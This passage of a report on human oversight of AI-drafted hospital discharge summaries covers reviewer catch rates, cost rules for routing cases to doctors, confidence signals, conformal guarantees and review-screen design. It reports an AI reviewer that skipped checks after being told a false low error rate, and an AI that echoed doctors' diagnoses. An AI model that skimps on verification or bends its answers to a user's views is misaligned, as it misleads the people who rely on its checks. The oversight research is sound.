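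The more accurate a model is, the more harm a reviewer can do by changing correct output. If the doctors introduced an error into 1% of the 985 correct summaries, they would add about ten errors a day while removing about five. This may partly explain why people working with a more accurate AI tend to do worse than the AI alone.

Over time, people may lose the skill they need to catch errors. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have caused the drop.

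### Which errors people catch

People are good at catching errors that conflict with something they know or can see. A doctor who treated the 74-year-old patient would know that the chest X-ray in her summary was invented, because nobody had ordered one, and a programmer can see when a software test fails. Reviewers are much worse at catching a plausible statement that they could only disprove by looking something up, such as "Continue ibuprofen" when the doctor does not remember why the ward stopped it.

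Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice. In the cardiology trial, cardiologists reported that AMIE had missed nothing in 93.5% of cases, but the specialists found important content missing from 17.8% of the final assessments. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the cardiologists judged AMIE's work and the specialists judged what the cardiologists wrote with its help. They still suggest that a reviewer can be satisfied with an incomplete answer. Some of the 12 errors in reasons, advice and wording that remain each day are omissions.

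Even for one kind of error, catch rates vary too much to generalize from one setting to another. In the coding study, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, which the researchers had not expected to be so much harder. The rate also depends on what counts as a catch. Participants produced evidence of the defect in at least 49% of cases and fixed it in 39%, and a study could reasonably report either figure as its catch rate.

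If the hospital's doctors caught 82% of errors, as in the paediatric trial, they would miss about three of the 15 remaining errors a day. If they caught 15.8%, as in the study of junior clinicians, they would miss 12 or 13. The hospital would have to test its own doctors on its own drafts to find out which estimate is closer.

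## Deciding which cases a person reviews

The hospital's doctors would probably catch more of the 15 errors a day if they had more time for each summary, but they don't have that time for all 1,000. Routing lets them concentrate on the summaries where a review is likely to prevent the most harm.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a summary contains a consequential error with probability p, and an uncorrected error causes a loss L. A reviewer has a catch rate c, and each review costs k. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is (1 − c)pL plus the cost of the review. A review is therefore worthwhile when

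p × L × c > k.

Suppose an uncorrected error costs £5,000 on average, counting extra treatment and harm to the patient. Doctors catch 60% of errors, and a review takes ten minutes of their time, worth £10. A review is then worthwhile when p, the chance that a summary contains an error, is above 10 / (5,000 × 0.6), which is 0.33%, or one in 300. The hospital's average summary has a 1.5% chance of containing an error, so reviewing it saves £45 on average and costs £10.

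The same reasoning applies to how long a review should take. If ten more minutes raises the catch rate from 60% to 75%, it saves 0.15 × £5,000 × p. This exceeds £10 only when p is above 1.33%, so the longer review makes sense only for riskier summaries.

A low catch rate raises the threshold. If doctors caught only 15.8% of errors, as the junior clinicians did, a review would be worthwhile only when p was above about 1.3%. The hospital would then do better to improve the reviews than to do fewer of them. Reviewers' own mistakes also raise the threshold. If doctors introduced an equally costly error into one in every 1,000 correct summaries, each review would cost about £5 more, and the threshold would rise from 0.33% to 0.5%.

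*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, given the loss from an error and the loss from declining. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same condition to asking an expert, which is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee.

### Cases that always need a person

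The rule expresses all harm as an average sum of money, which leaves out some things that matter, such as rights. If a computer refuses someone's loan application, that person may be entitled to human intervention, however small the chance of an error.

Another consideration is irreversible harm. An average loss of £5,000 can include many trivial errors and an occasional death, and savings elsewhere do not make up for the death. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for use. The method lets a team set a separate limit on the probability of a particular severe event, and a system that exceeds the limit fails even if its average results are good.

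The rule also doesn't account for which patients the errors affect. Suppose the hospital releases 800 summaries without review and three contain errors, a rate of 0.375%. If 50 of the 800 patients spoke to their doctors through an interpreter, and two of the three errors are in their summaries, the error rate is 4% for those patients and 0.13% for the other 750.

Some summaries should therefore go to a doctor whatever their estimated risk. These include any that a person must review because the law requires it or the patient has asked for it, and any that start, stop or change a drug such as apixaban, where a mistake could kill the patient. The hospital should also send a doctor any summary based on a record with an unresolved conflict, and summaries for patient groups in which nobody has measured the system's error rate.

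### Signals that a summary may be wrong

For all other summaries, the rule needs a value of p, which the hospital can only estimate from signals. One way to measure a signal is to draw random pairs of one wrong and one right answer and count how often the signal marks the wrong one as riskier. This happens every time with a perfect signal and half the time with guessing.

**Stated confidence** is the easiest signal to obtain, because the team can ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 medical examination questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The model got 237 wrong, and it gave a probability of at least 90% for 180 of those. A rule that released every answer at or above 90% without review would have let through about three quarters of the errors.

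GPT-6 Sol's probabilities were more useful for ranking its answers than for estimating how often they were right. Of the half with the highest probabilities, 94% were right, compared with 83% overall. A team should therefore set its threshold for human review by checking real cases, rather than assuming that answers rated 90% likely are right nine times in ten.

Sometimes ranking cases by a model's confidence doesn't help either. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that three models gave almost the same confidence, just over 4 out of 5, whether dermatologists found a case easy or difficult. The paper advises against using these models' confidence to decide which cases a clinician sees. Asking a model to check its own answer has mixed results. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking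 improved the ranking of answers to science questions but helped less on questions built around common misconceptions. The paper warns that self-checking can do harm by raising confidence in wrong answers.

**Disagreement between samples** can reveal a guess, as it did when a model gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, but not an error that the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra samples for each question that a model had answered wrongly and separated the errors that varied from those that stayed the same. They tested semantic entropy, a score that groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Across four models, it ranked a varying error as riskier than a right answer 82% to 92% of the time. For repeated errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, which is no better than chance and often worse, because samples can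 agree more on a repeated error than on a right answer.

Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that they repeated in every sample. A second model may help with the repeated errors, because Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Kim and colleagues found much more overlap, but Tan and colleagues counted only cases where the second model also gave the same wrong answer in every sample. All of these models are now old.

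A failed check is a strong reason to involve a person, but a summary that passes every check may still be wrong. No check caught the hospital's 15 remaining errors, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that a problem was flagged in only 31% of failed runs. A doctor could also read in full any summary that the software has already had to correct, because patient notes that caused one error may have caused others.

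**Unusual inputs** include a very long record, a rare disease or notes from a ward not included in the hospital's tests. Software can detect many of these, but most unusual records cause no error, and the ibuprofen error came from an ordinary one. The model is also unreliable at identifying questions it cannot answer. The medical examination had 162 questions for which the right choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", and GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 8.6% of them.

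Ordinary software can select cases for review by **the type of action**, without relying on the model's judgement. For example, it can hold every payment above a limit, or every summary that changes a blood thinner. The type of action indicates how much harm an error could do, but not how likely an error is. Someone also has to list the dangerous actions in advance, and few people would have thought to include an agent renaming its own chat account.

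### What routing could save the hospital

Suppose the hospital combines these signals into a risk score, and doctors spend 20 minutes instead of 10 on each of the 200 riskiest summaries. The extra time raises their catch rate from 60% to 75%.

| Plan | Errors in the reviewed summaries | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Doctors' time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 167 hours |
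| Review the riskiest 200, with good routing | 12 | 9 | 6 | 67 hours |
| Review the riskiest 200, when confident errors escape routing | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 67 hours |

With good routing, the hospital gets the same result with 40% of the work. If the score depends heavily on the model's confidence and misses half of the expected errors, 10 or 11 errors remain.

Even with good routing, the other 800 summaries are worth reviewing, because they contain three errors, a rate of 0.375%, which is slightly above the 0.33% threshold. A ten-minute review of each summary would cost £10 and save £11.25 on average, so the main reason to skip them is that the doctors do not have another 133 hours a day. With poor routing, the other 800 contain nine errors, and each review would save about £34 on average.

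The hospital would find it hard to notice that routing had failed. Doctors would find four or five errors a day instead of nine, and a manager could easily conclude that the summaries had improved, because the missed errors would be in summaries nobody reads.

Doctors should therefore also review a random sample of the summaries that the system judged safe. If they check 40 of the 800 each day, they will check 800 in 20 days, and those should contain about three errors if routing works and nine if it does not. The sample has to be random, because a doctor who picks summaries that look suspicious is only adding another routing signal.

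### Methods that come with a guarantee

Summaries that doctors have checked can also help the hospital choose its threshold. Three families of methods use such labelled cases, with different guarantees:

| Method | How it works | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Releases an output only if its risk score is low enough | With a suitable statistical test, a limit on the error rate among released outputs, at a stated level of confidence | New cases resemble the labelled ones |
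| Learning to defer | Trains a router to choose the model or the person, whichever is likely to do better | With enough data, training approaches the best possible router, but there is no fixed limit on errors | Labelled cases include people's answers, and neither the people nor the mix of cases changes |
| Conformal methods | Set a threshold so that a chosen kind of failure stays below a chosen rate | A limit on the failure rate, often only on average | New cases and labelled cases come from the same population |

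A strict limit on the error rate is hard to guarantee. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested selective prediction with 11 small models on two sets of questions, using the models' stated confidence and 200 labelled questions from each set. The aim was 95% confidence that no more than 20% of the released answers were wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set met this limit, and none met a limit of 10%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.33% of its released summaries are faulty, the hospital would need doctors to check about 900 of them without finding an error.

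Shen also proves that recalibrating a model's confidence, a popular remedy, cannot help separate its errors from its right answers if the adjustment keeps the answers in the same order. Recalibration can make "80% sure" mean right 80% of the time, which makes the numbers easier to interpret. But any threshold still splits the answers in one of the same ways as before, so separating more of the errors from the right answers requires a better signal.

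A team can work out the least it must hold back before it tries any of these methods. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the team wants no more than a share α of the released outputs to be wrong, it must hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. This is the share when every output held back is wrong, so that no effort goes to waste. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the formula in a more general form. To get from 1.5% to 0.375%, the hospital would have to hold back at least 1.1% of its summaries, or about 12 a day. It holds back 200, and the other 188 are the price of an imperfect risk score. Kotte also moved thresholds from one dataset to another where the model made more errors than the target allowed, and the released outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. A hospital that changes its model or opens a new ward needs new labelled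 cases.

Learning to defer takes into account that people also make mistakes. A router trained on both the model's results and the doctors' might leave date calculations to the system and send doubtful reasons for stopping a drug to a doctor. The guarantee for learning to defer is mainly about the training method. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its theory does not show that a real network, trained on limited data, reaches the best possible router. Most of these methods also assume that a person is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) instead gives the router a record of the expert's recent results, so that it can send fewer cases to someone who is getting tired. This worked better than earlier methods on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech, but to use it, a hospital would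 need to find out quickly which of its doctors' decisions were right.

### Routing sentences instead of whole summaries

The conformal method closest to the hospital's problem flags individual sentences. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had one model summarise medical texts and another judge whether the source supported each sentence. Their system flags sentences with low support, and they wanted no more than 15% of summaries to contain a hallucination that it had failed to flag. They chose the threshold with the fewest flags for which

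(labelled summaries with a missed hallucination + 1) / (labelled summaries + 1) ≤ 0.15.

The 1 added to the numerator conservatively counts the next, unseen summary as a failure. With 350 labelled summaries, the threshold may miss hallucinations in at most 51 of them.

On real discharge summaries, the system flagged 22.6% of sentences, about eight per summary, and these contained 94.9% of the hallucinations. About 12.8% of the summaries still had at least one unflagged hallucination. That rate meets the target but is far too high for the hospital, although it includes trivial errors and the summaries came from an older model. Across five kinds of medical text, meeting the same target by holding back whole summaries would have meant rejecting 28% to 84% of them.

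Omissions were much harder to narrow down. The system had to show the reviewer 65.7% of the sentences in the record to find 90.9% of the omissions in the discharge summaries. For shorter texts such as X-ray reports, it had to show 26.4% of the sentences.

The guarantee also depends on who labelled the cases. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 for most of the labels and a smaller version of it as the judge. When they added labelling errors that matched the judge's own mistakes, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%. A hospital can avoid relying on a related model by having clinicians label the cases.

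### When an average guarantee hides the danger

A guarantee about all cases may offer little protection to the few that matter. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a system, one not based on a language model, that decides which lung cancer patients' cases need human review. Suppose its predictions must include the true outcome for 90% of patients. In the study, 22.8% of patients had the serious outcome the system was meant to predict. If all the permitted misses fell on these patients, the system could be wrong about 44% of them and still meet its guarantee.

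The problem is worse when errors are rare. If the hospital released all 1,000 summaries without review, 98.5% would be free of consequential errors, well above a 90% target. To be useful to the hospital, a guarantee has to limit the share of faulty summaries that escape review.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard conformal method on examination questions grouped by subject and difficulty. When the mix of groups changed moderately, the method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group solved this for two of the three models on one set of questions, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. With separate thresholds, the hospital would have to review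 more summaries for patients with interpreters, and it would need enough labelled summaries from that group to set the group's threshold.

### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

A model that is better at recognising its own errors needs less human review, even if it makes just as many errors. Chatrath and colleagues tested this with READY on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Sixteen AI systems answered the questions and stated their confidence. For each system, the researchers used half of the cases to set a confidence threshold below which a case would go to a person, then tested that threshold on the other half.

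On the cases used to set the thresholds, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To show that at least 76% of final answers would be right, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

share released × accuracy of released answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review.

The published results imply that about 84% of the answers Sonnet 5's threshold released without human review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, a system's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

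No person reviewed these cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and they calculated how far that accuracy could fall before each arrangement missed the target. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's needed 81%. The share of cases sent for review also depends on which confidence values a model uses. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and separated its errors from its correct answers better, but it needed almost twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold was stricter than necessary.

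A target of 76% is also very low for medicine. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. Routing then saves almost no review work, and a hospital that needs such reliability has to find a better model or a better signal.

### Routing in breast screening

The best evidence that routing can work in practice comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial in which AI support raised cancer detection and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the trial's software is a convolutional neural network, a type of program widely used to analyse images, rather than a language model.

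Two radiologists usually read each mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the trial's AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, so the trial cannot separate the effect of this help from that of assigning radiologists by risk score.

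*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with two readers. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the two-reader group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a clear result.

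In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports reviewing low-risk cases less, but not releasing them unreviewed. The hospital could similarly spend 20 minutes on each of the riskiest 200 summaries and 10 on each of the other 800. This would take 200 hours a day and leave about four errors if routing worked well. If routing missed half of the expected errors, about five would remain, compared with 10 or 11 if nobody read the other 800.

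The risk score was much better at picking out cancers that radiologists found than those they did not. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A hospital that tests its routing only on errors its doctors have already found could therefore overestimate how well the routing works.

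## Setting up the review so that errors are found

Sending a summary to a doctor only helps if the doctor can find its errors. According to Gaube and colleagues, this depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. The design of the review affects all three. An instruction to continue ibuprofen looks normal on a finished leaflet, but the doctor would probably question it if it appeared next to the note to stop the drug.

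### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

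| | Suggestion shown at once | Think-first designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Thinking first helped, but people still did much better on these questions without the AI. The three think-first designs had similar results, so choosing first was not clearly better than a 30-second wait. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them from following wrong advice.

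Across all questions, whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong, accuracy was 56% when the suggestion appeared at once and 57% with the think-first designs. These averages imply that thinking first lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, though the drop may be due to chance. If it is real, and a missed error does as much harm as an unnecessary correction, thinking first helps only when the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. The hospital's summaries are wrong in 1.5% of cases, so its doctors should decide first only where a missed error would do far more harm than an unnecessary correction, as with blood thinners.

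Experts also follow the AI less when they decide first. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their minds, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Deciding first took no extra time. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answer at the start did slightly better.

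*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing doctors an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. It involved 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, although the AI-first group did better on final diagnoses and next steps. The trial measured the quality of the doctors' answers, not how often they caught the AI's errors.

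It also revealed a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. The AI seems to have followed the doctor. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same kind of influence, which can spread a doctor's mistake as easily as a correct idea. The hospital's system should therefore finish its medicines list before it receives anything from the doctor, and ordinary software should compare that list with the doctor's.

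### What to show beside each claim

A screen can support a claim with the AI's explanation or with the source. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People could have noticed that the main source of carbohydrates was missing by comparing the list with the picture, but nothing made them do so, and most followed the wrong suggestion.

Software developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents to write code. The developers rarely watched an agent at work and put most of their effort into setting limits, agreeing on a plan and reviewing the result. When reviewing, many checked the agent's plan instead of its code, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output. Some also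 trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to notice a mistake. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in 2025, so habits may differ elsewhere or have changed since.

A source passage is more useful to a reviewer than an explanation because it can show that the claim is wrong, although there seem to be no trials that directly compare the two with people reviewing AI-written letters. The screen should show every entry that names the drug, because a model that selects only one passage could select the list of home medicines instead of the later note.

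Checking claim by claim in this way can find the ibuprofen error, but not a missing blood test or two true sentences that mislead together. Somebody has to read the whole letter to find those. Claim-by-claim checking is also slow. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

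When these participants designed their own screens, they grouped the answers so they could start with borderline or unusual ones. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting each mark because it encouraged them to regrade everything. Leaving it out makes sense if the aim is to find where an AI grader goes wrong. But a hospital has to get each patient's medicines right, so its doctors should check the medicines one by one and read the rest of the letter as a whole.

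### What to ask the reviewer

"Is this correct?" is a poor question because a reviewer can answer yes without looking anything up. General warnings don't make a reviewer check anything either. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its errors, and wrong advice still misled them. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts at the moment of decision, such as checklists, improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance.

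The choice of question put to reviewers matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced reliance on bad plans the most, and it didn't make the task feel harder. Combining the two questions brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a hospital shouldn't choose its questions by asking doctors which they prefer.

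Asking reviewers how much they agree with an output is also risky when the error is small. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts saw an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They detected 55% of the errors when the rating was off by four points but only 29% when it was off by two. Detecting a slightly wrong dose requires comparing numbers, which software can do.

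For each medicine, the hospital could ask the doctor, "Does she need this from now on, and which entry shows it?" The doctor has to look at the record to answer. If every letter came with 20 such questions, doctors would probably tick them off without checking, so the hospital should ask only about errors that its automatic checks miss.

### How much time to allow

The right amount of checking depends on how often the drafts are wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes this with a simple model. Suppose a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is present, and the chance of still having missed it falls exponentially as the reviewer keeps looking. Repairing the error takes R minutes if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if somebody else has to deal with it later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate q is above

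q* = κ / (c − R),

and the best checking time is κ × ln(q / q*).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold q* is 0.85%. If 15% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should spend 14.4 minutes on each, and if 1.5% are wrong, 2.9 minutes. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. According to this model, a better AI saves review time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its own error rate drops below the threshold. A reviewer who believes that 1.5% of drafts are wrong when the true figure is 15% stops after 2.9 minutes and lets through ten times as many errors as one who knows the true figure.

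Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, not on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs with nine figures each, which it could check against company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. In the main comparison, 30% of the draft briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave this rate, the reviewer missed no errors. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

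The AI reviewer's choice not to check every figure was reasonable given the false 3% rate. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing 600 minutes is an average loss of only 18 minutes. Every missed error was in a figure the reviewer had not looked up, and whenever it looked up the right line, it corrected the mistake. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

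People may respond differently, but the hospital could easily mislead its doctors in the same way. If routing works well, 6% of the 200 riskiest summaries contain a consequential error, compared with 1.5% of all summaries. A manager who tells the doctors reviewing those 200 that "98.5% of summaries are fine" understates the error rate in that group by a factor of four.

Time limits should also allow for tiredness. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-generated video advertisements, one reviewer checked 60 advertisements without help. Between the first 20 and the last 20, the share of scenes in which this reviewer marked the product as wrong fell from 25% to 12%, and the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. When the same reviewer saw the AI judges' findings, the share stayed between 50% and 61%. These figures come from one person, and more marks don't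 necessarily mean more real errors. When reviewers marked a product as wrong by accepting an AI finding, they also kept the AI's description of the problem 91% of the time, so the flags may influence what reviewers notice as well as keep them attentive.

### One reader or two

A second reader helps less than one might expect, because two doctors tend to miss some of the same errors. If each misses 40% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.25, adding a second reader doubles the work and raises the catch rate from 60% to 78%. If each doctor reads less carefully because a colleague will also look, and so misses 55% of errors, the pair catches only 64%.

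Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to hiring and wrote down who did what: two official overseers could each leave a problem to the other. Good evidence comparing one reader with two for AI-written letters is hard to find, so the hospital would do better to give its readers different jobs. A pharmacist could check the medicines against the record, and the doctor who treated the patient could check the reasons and the advice.

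The second reader could also be an AI that checks the person's work. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), language models flagged papers that people had wrongly excluded from a literature review. The study recommends this kind of double-checking but notes that its benefit has not yet been measured.

### After a refusal

Finding an error helps little unless someone acts on it. A doctor who doubts a line may not know the right answer or have time to find it. One group in Faas and colleagues' workshops therefore separated detecting errors from fixing them. In the hospital, a doctor could mark a line as doubtful in a few seconds, and the software would hold the leaflet and send the question to the ward.

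Corrections can introduce new errors. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study felt they had to review all the code again after every fix, because the agent might have changed other parts. Rerunning steps 3 to 5 after a correction could likewise change other parts of the hospital's leaflet. The software should keep the lines the doctor has approved and highlight any that changed.

### Redesigning the medicines list

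Suppose the hospital's first screen shows the finished leaflet and a single "Approve" button. The new screen appears after step 3, before the model writes the letter. Ordinary software collects every entry that names a medicine, and the doctor decides what should happen to each one. The doctor also asks the patient what she buys without a prescription. Only then does the screen reveal the system's list:

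| Medicine | What the record contains | Doctor's decision | System's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | On the home list, but a later note stops it because of apixaban | Stop | Continue |
| Apixaban | New prescription | Start | Start |
| Sleeping tablet | Prescribed for nights in hospital only | Stop | Continue |
| Antibiotic | Seven days from 2 March | Until 8 March | Until 8 March |
| Aspirin | Nothing, but the patient mentions it | Stop | Missing |

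The doctor then settles the three differences and gives a reason for each. Each change to the screen targets a particular error:

| Old screen | New screen | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| The draft comes first | The doctor decides from the record first | Accepting "continue ibuprofen" because it looks normal |
| No sources | Every entry that names the drug | Relying on the home list and missing the later note |
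| Only medicines the system found | A question to the patient | Leaving out the aspirin |
| "Approve?" | "Does she need this from now on?" | Sending her home with the sleeping tablet |
| No reasons | A reason for every change | Suggesting that ibuprofen disturbed her heartbeat |
| One button for everything | A separate decision on each difference | Overlooking one wrong line among many right ones |
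| A new draft after each correction | Changed lines highlighted | Missing an error that the correction introduced |

At 20 seconds per medicine, a list of eight would take less than three minutes, plus the time to settle the differences. Nobody has tested this screen. The search may miss a misspelt drug name, for example, or a doctor in a hurry may copy the latest entry without reading it. Most of the 15 errors a day would also be left to other checks, because only three involve medicines, doses or dates, and the column of reasons would catch some of the other 12 at best. The medicines list is still a good place to start because a mistake there can kill the patient.

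### Workload, skills and the freedom to refuse

If no doctor reviews for more than two hours a day, the hospital needs 34 doctors to share the 67 hours of review for the riskiest 200 summaries. The two-hour limit is a guess, since the evidence on tiredness above comes from one person and doesn't show how long a session should be. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. The hospital could start with short sessions and compare the results from the beginning and end of each.

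Reviewers also need a reason to care about the work. Some of Faas and colleagues' participants felt useless, bored or tired, while one who concentrated on saving students from failing unfairly had a better experience. The participants' screens included reminders to take breaks and ways to share odd answers with colleagues. The researchers relate these ideas to SMART, a model of good work covering stimulation, mastery, autonomy, contact with others and tolerable demands. The hospital could mix reviews with patient care and tell doctors what became of the errors they found. The workshops produced ideas but did not measure whether any of them raises the catch rate.

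Keeping reviewers skilled is a harder problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people to deal with whatever the machine can't handle. The operator then needs more skill in an emergency but has had less practice. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, but a doctor who only reviews finished medicines lists is in much the same position, because the doctor works out fewer difficult lists alone as the system improves.

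Deciding first on the most dangerous medicines keeps some of this skill in use. Each doctor could also write one complete list per shift from the record alone, giving the hospital an independent list to compare with the system's. How much practice is enough is unknown. The practice has to happen during working hours, so a hospital that counts all the time AI saves as a saving will have no time left for it.

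Finally, doctors must be able to refuse a summary without being penalized. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. If the hospital ranks doctors by how many summaries they complete per hour, a doctor who stops to question the ibuprofen falls behind one who approves it. Even without such targets, refusing can feel unkind. One participant in the grading workshops felt bad about taking away marks that the AI had wrongly given, and a doctor who holds back a leaflet keeps a patient waiting to go home. The hospital can make refusing easier by counting refusals as completed work and by giving the patient a short, hand-checked list of medicines to take home while the ward sorts out the rest.

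## Measuring the whole system before and after launch

The hospital's plan now includes automatic checks, a routing rule and a new review screen, but the error rates in the plan are still estimates. Before any AI-written summary goes to a patient, the hospital has to measure how many errors remain when all the parts are used together.

### What to test and what to compare it with

Testing the model alone cannot answer this, because reviewers remove some errors and introduce others. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, recommends validating the whole pathway, including how clinicians respond to the system and what happens to patients. For the hospital, this means testing the finished summaries, after the routing rule has chosen which ones a doctor reads and the doctors have corrected them.

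The hospital also needs to know the error rate of the process it would replace. Doctors' summaries contain errors too, and in the Imperial College study they scored worse for potential harm than the AI drafts. If the hospital insists on an error-free system, it might therefore keep an existing process that is more dangerous than the AI.

The South Korean study that JUCM describes was well designed for such a comparison because it included handwritten notes as well as edited and unedited AI drafts. Comparing the edited drafts with the handwritten notes shows whether the new process is better, and comparing the edited drafts with the unedited ones shows what the doctors contribute.

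Differences in skill between doctors can distort the result. In a trial at Duke University, Gao and colleagues had 20 participants from seven specialties work both with and without Scout, a tool that answers questions about patient records and cites its sources. The evaluators did not know which answers participants had produced with Scout.

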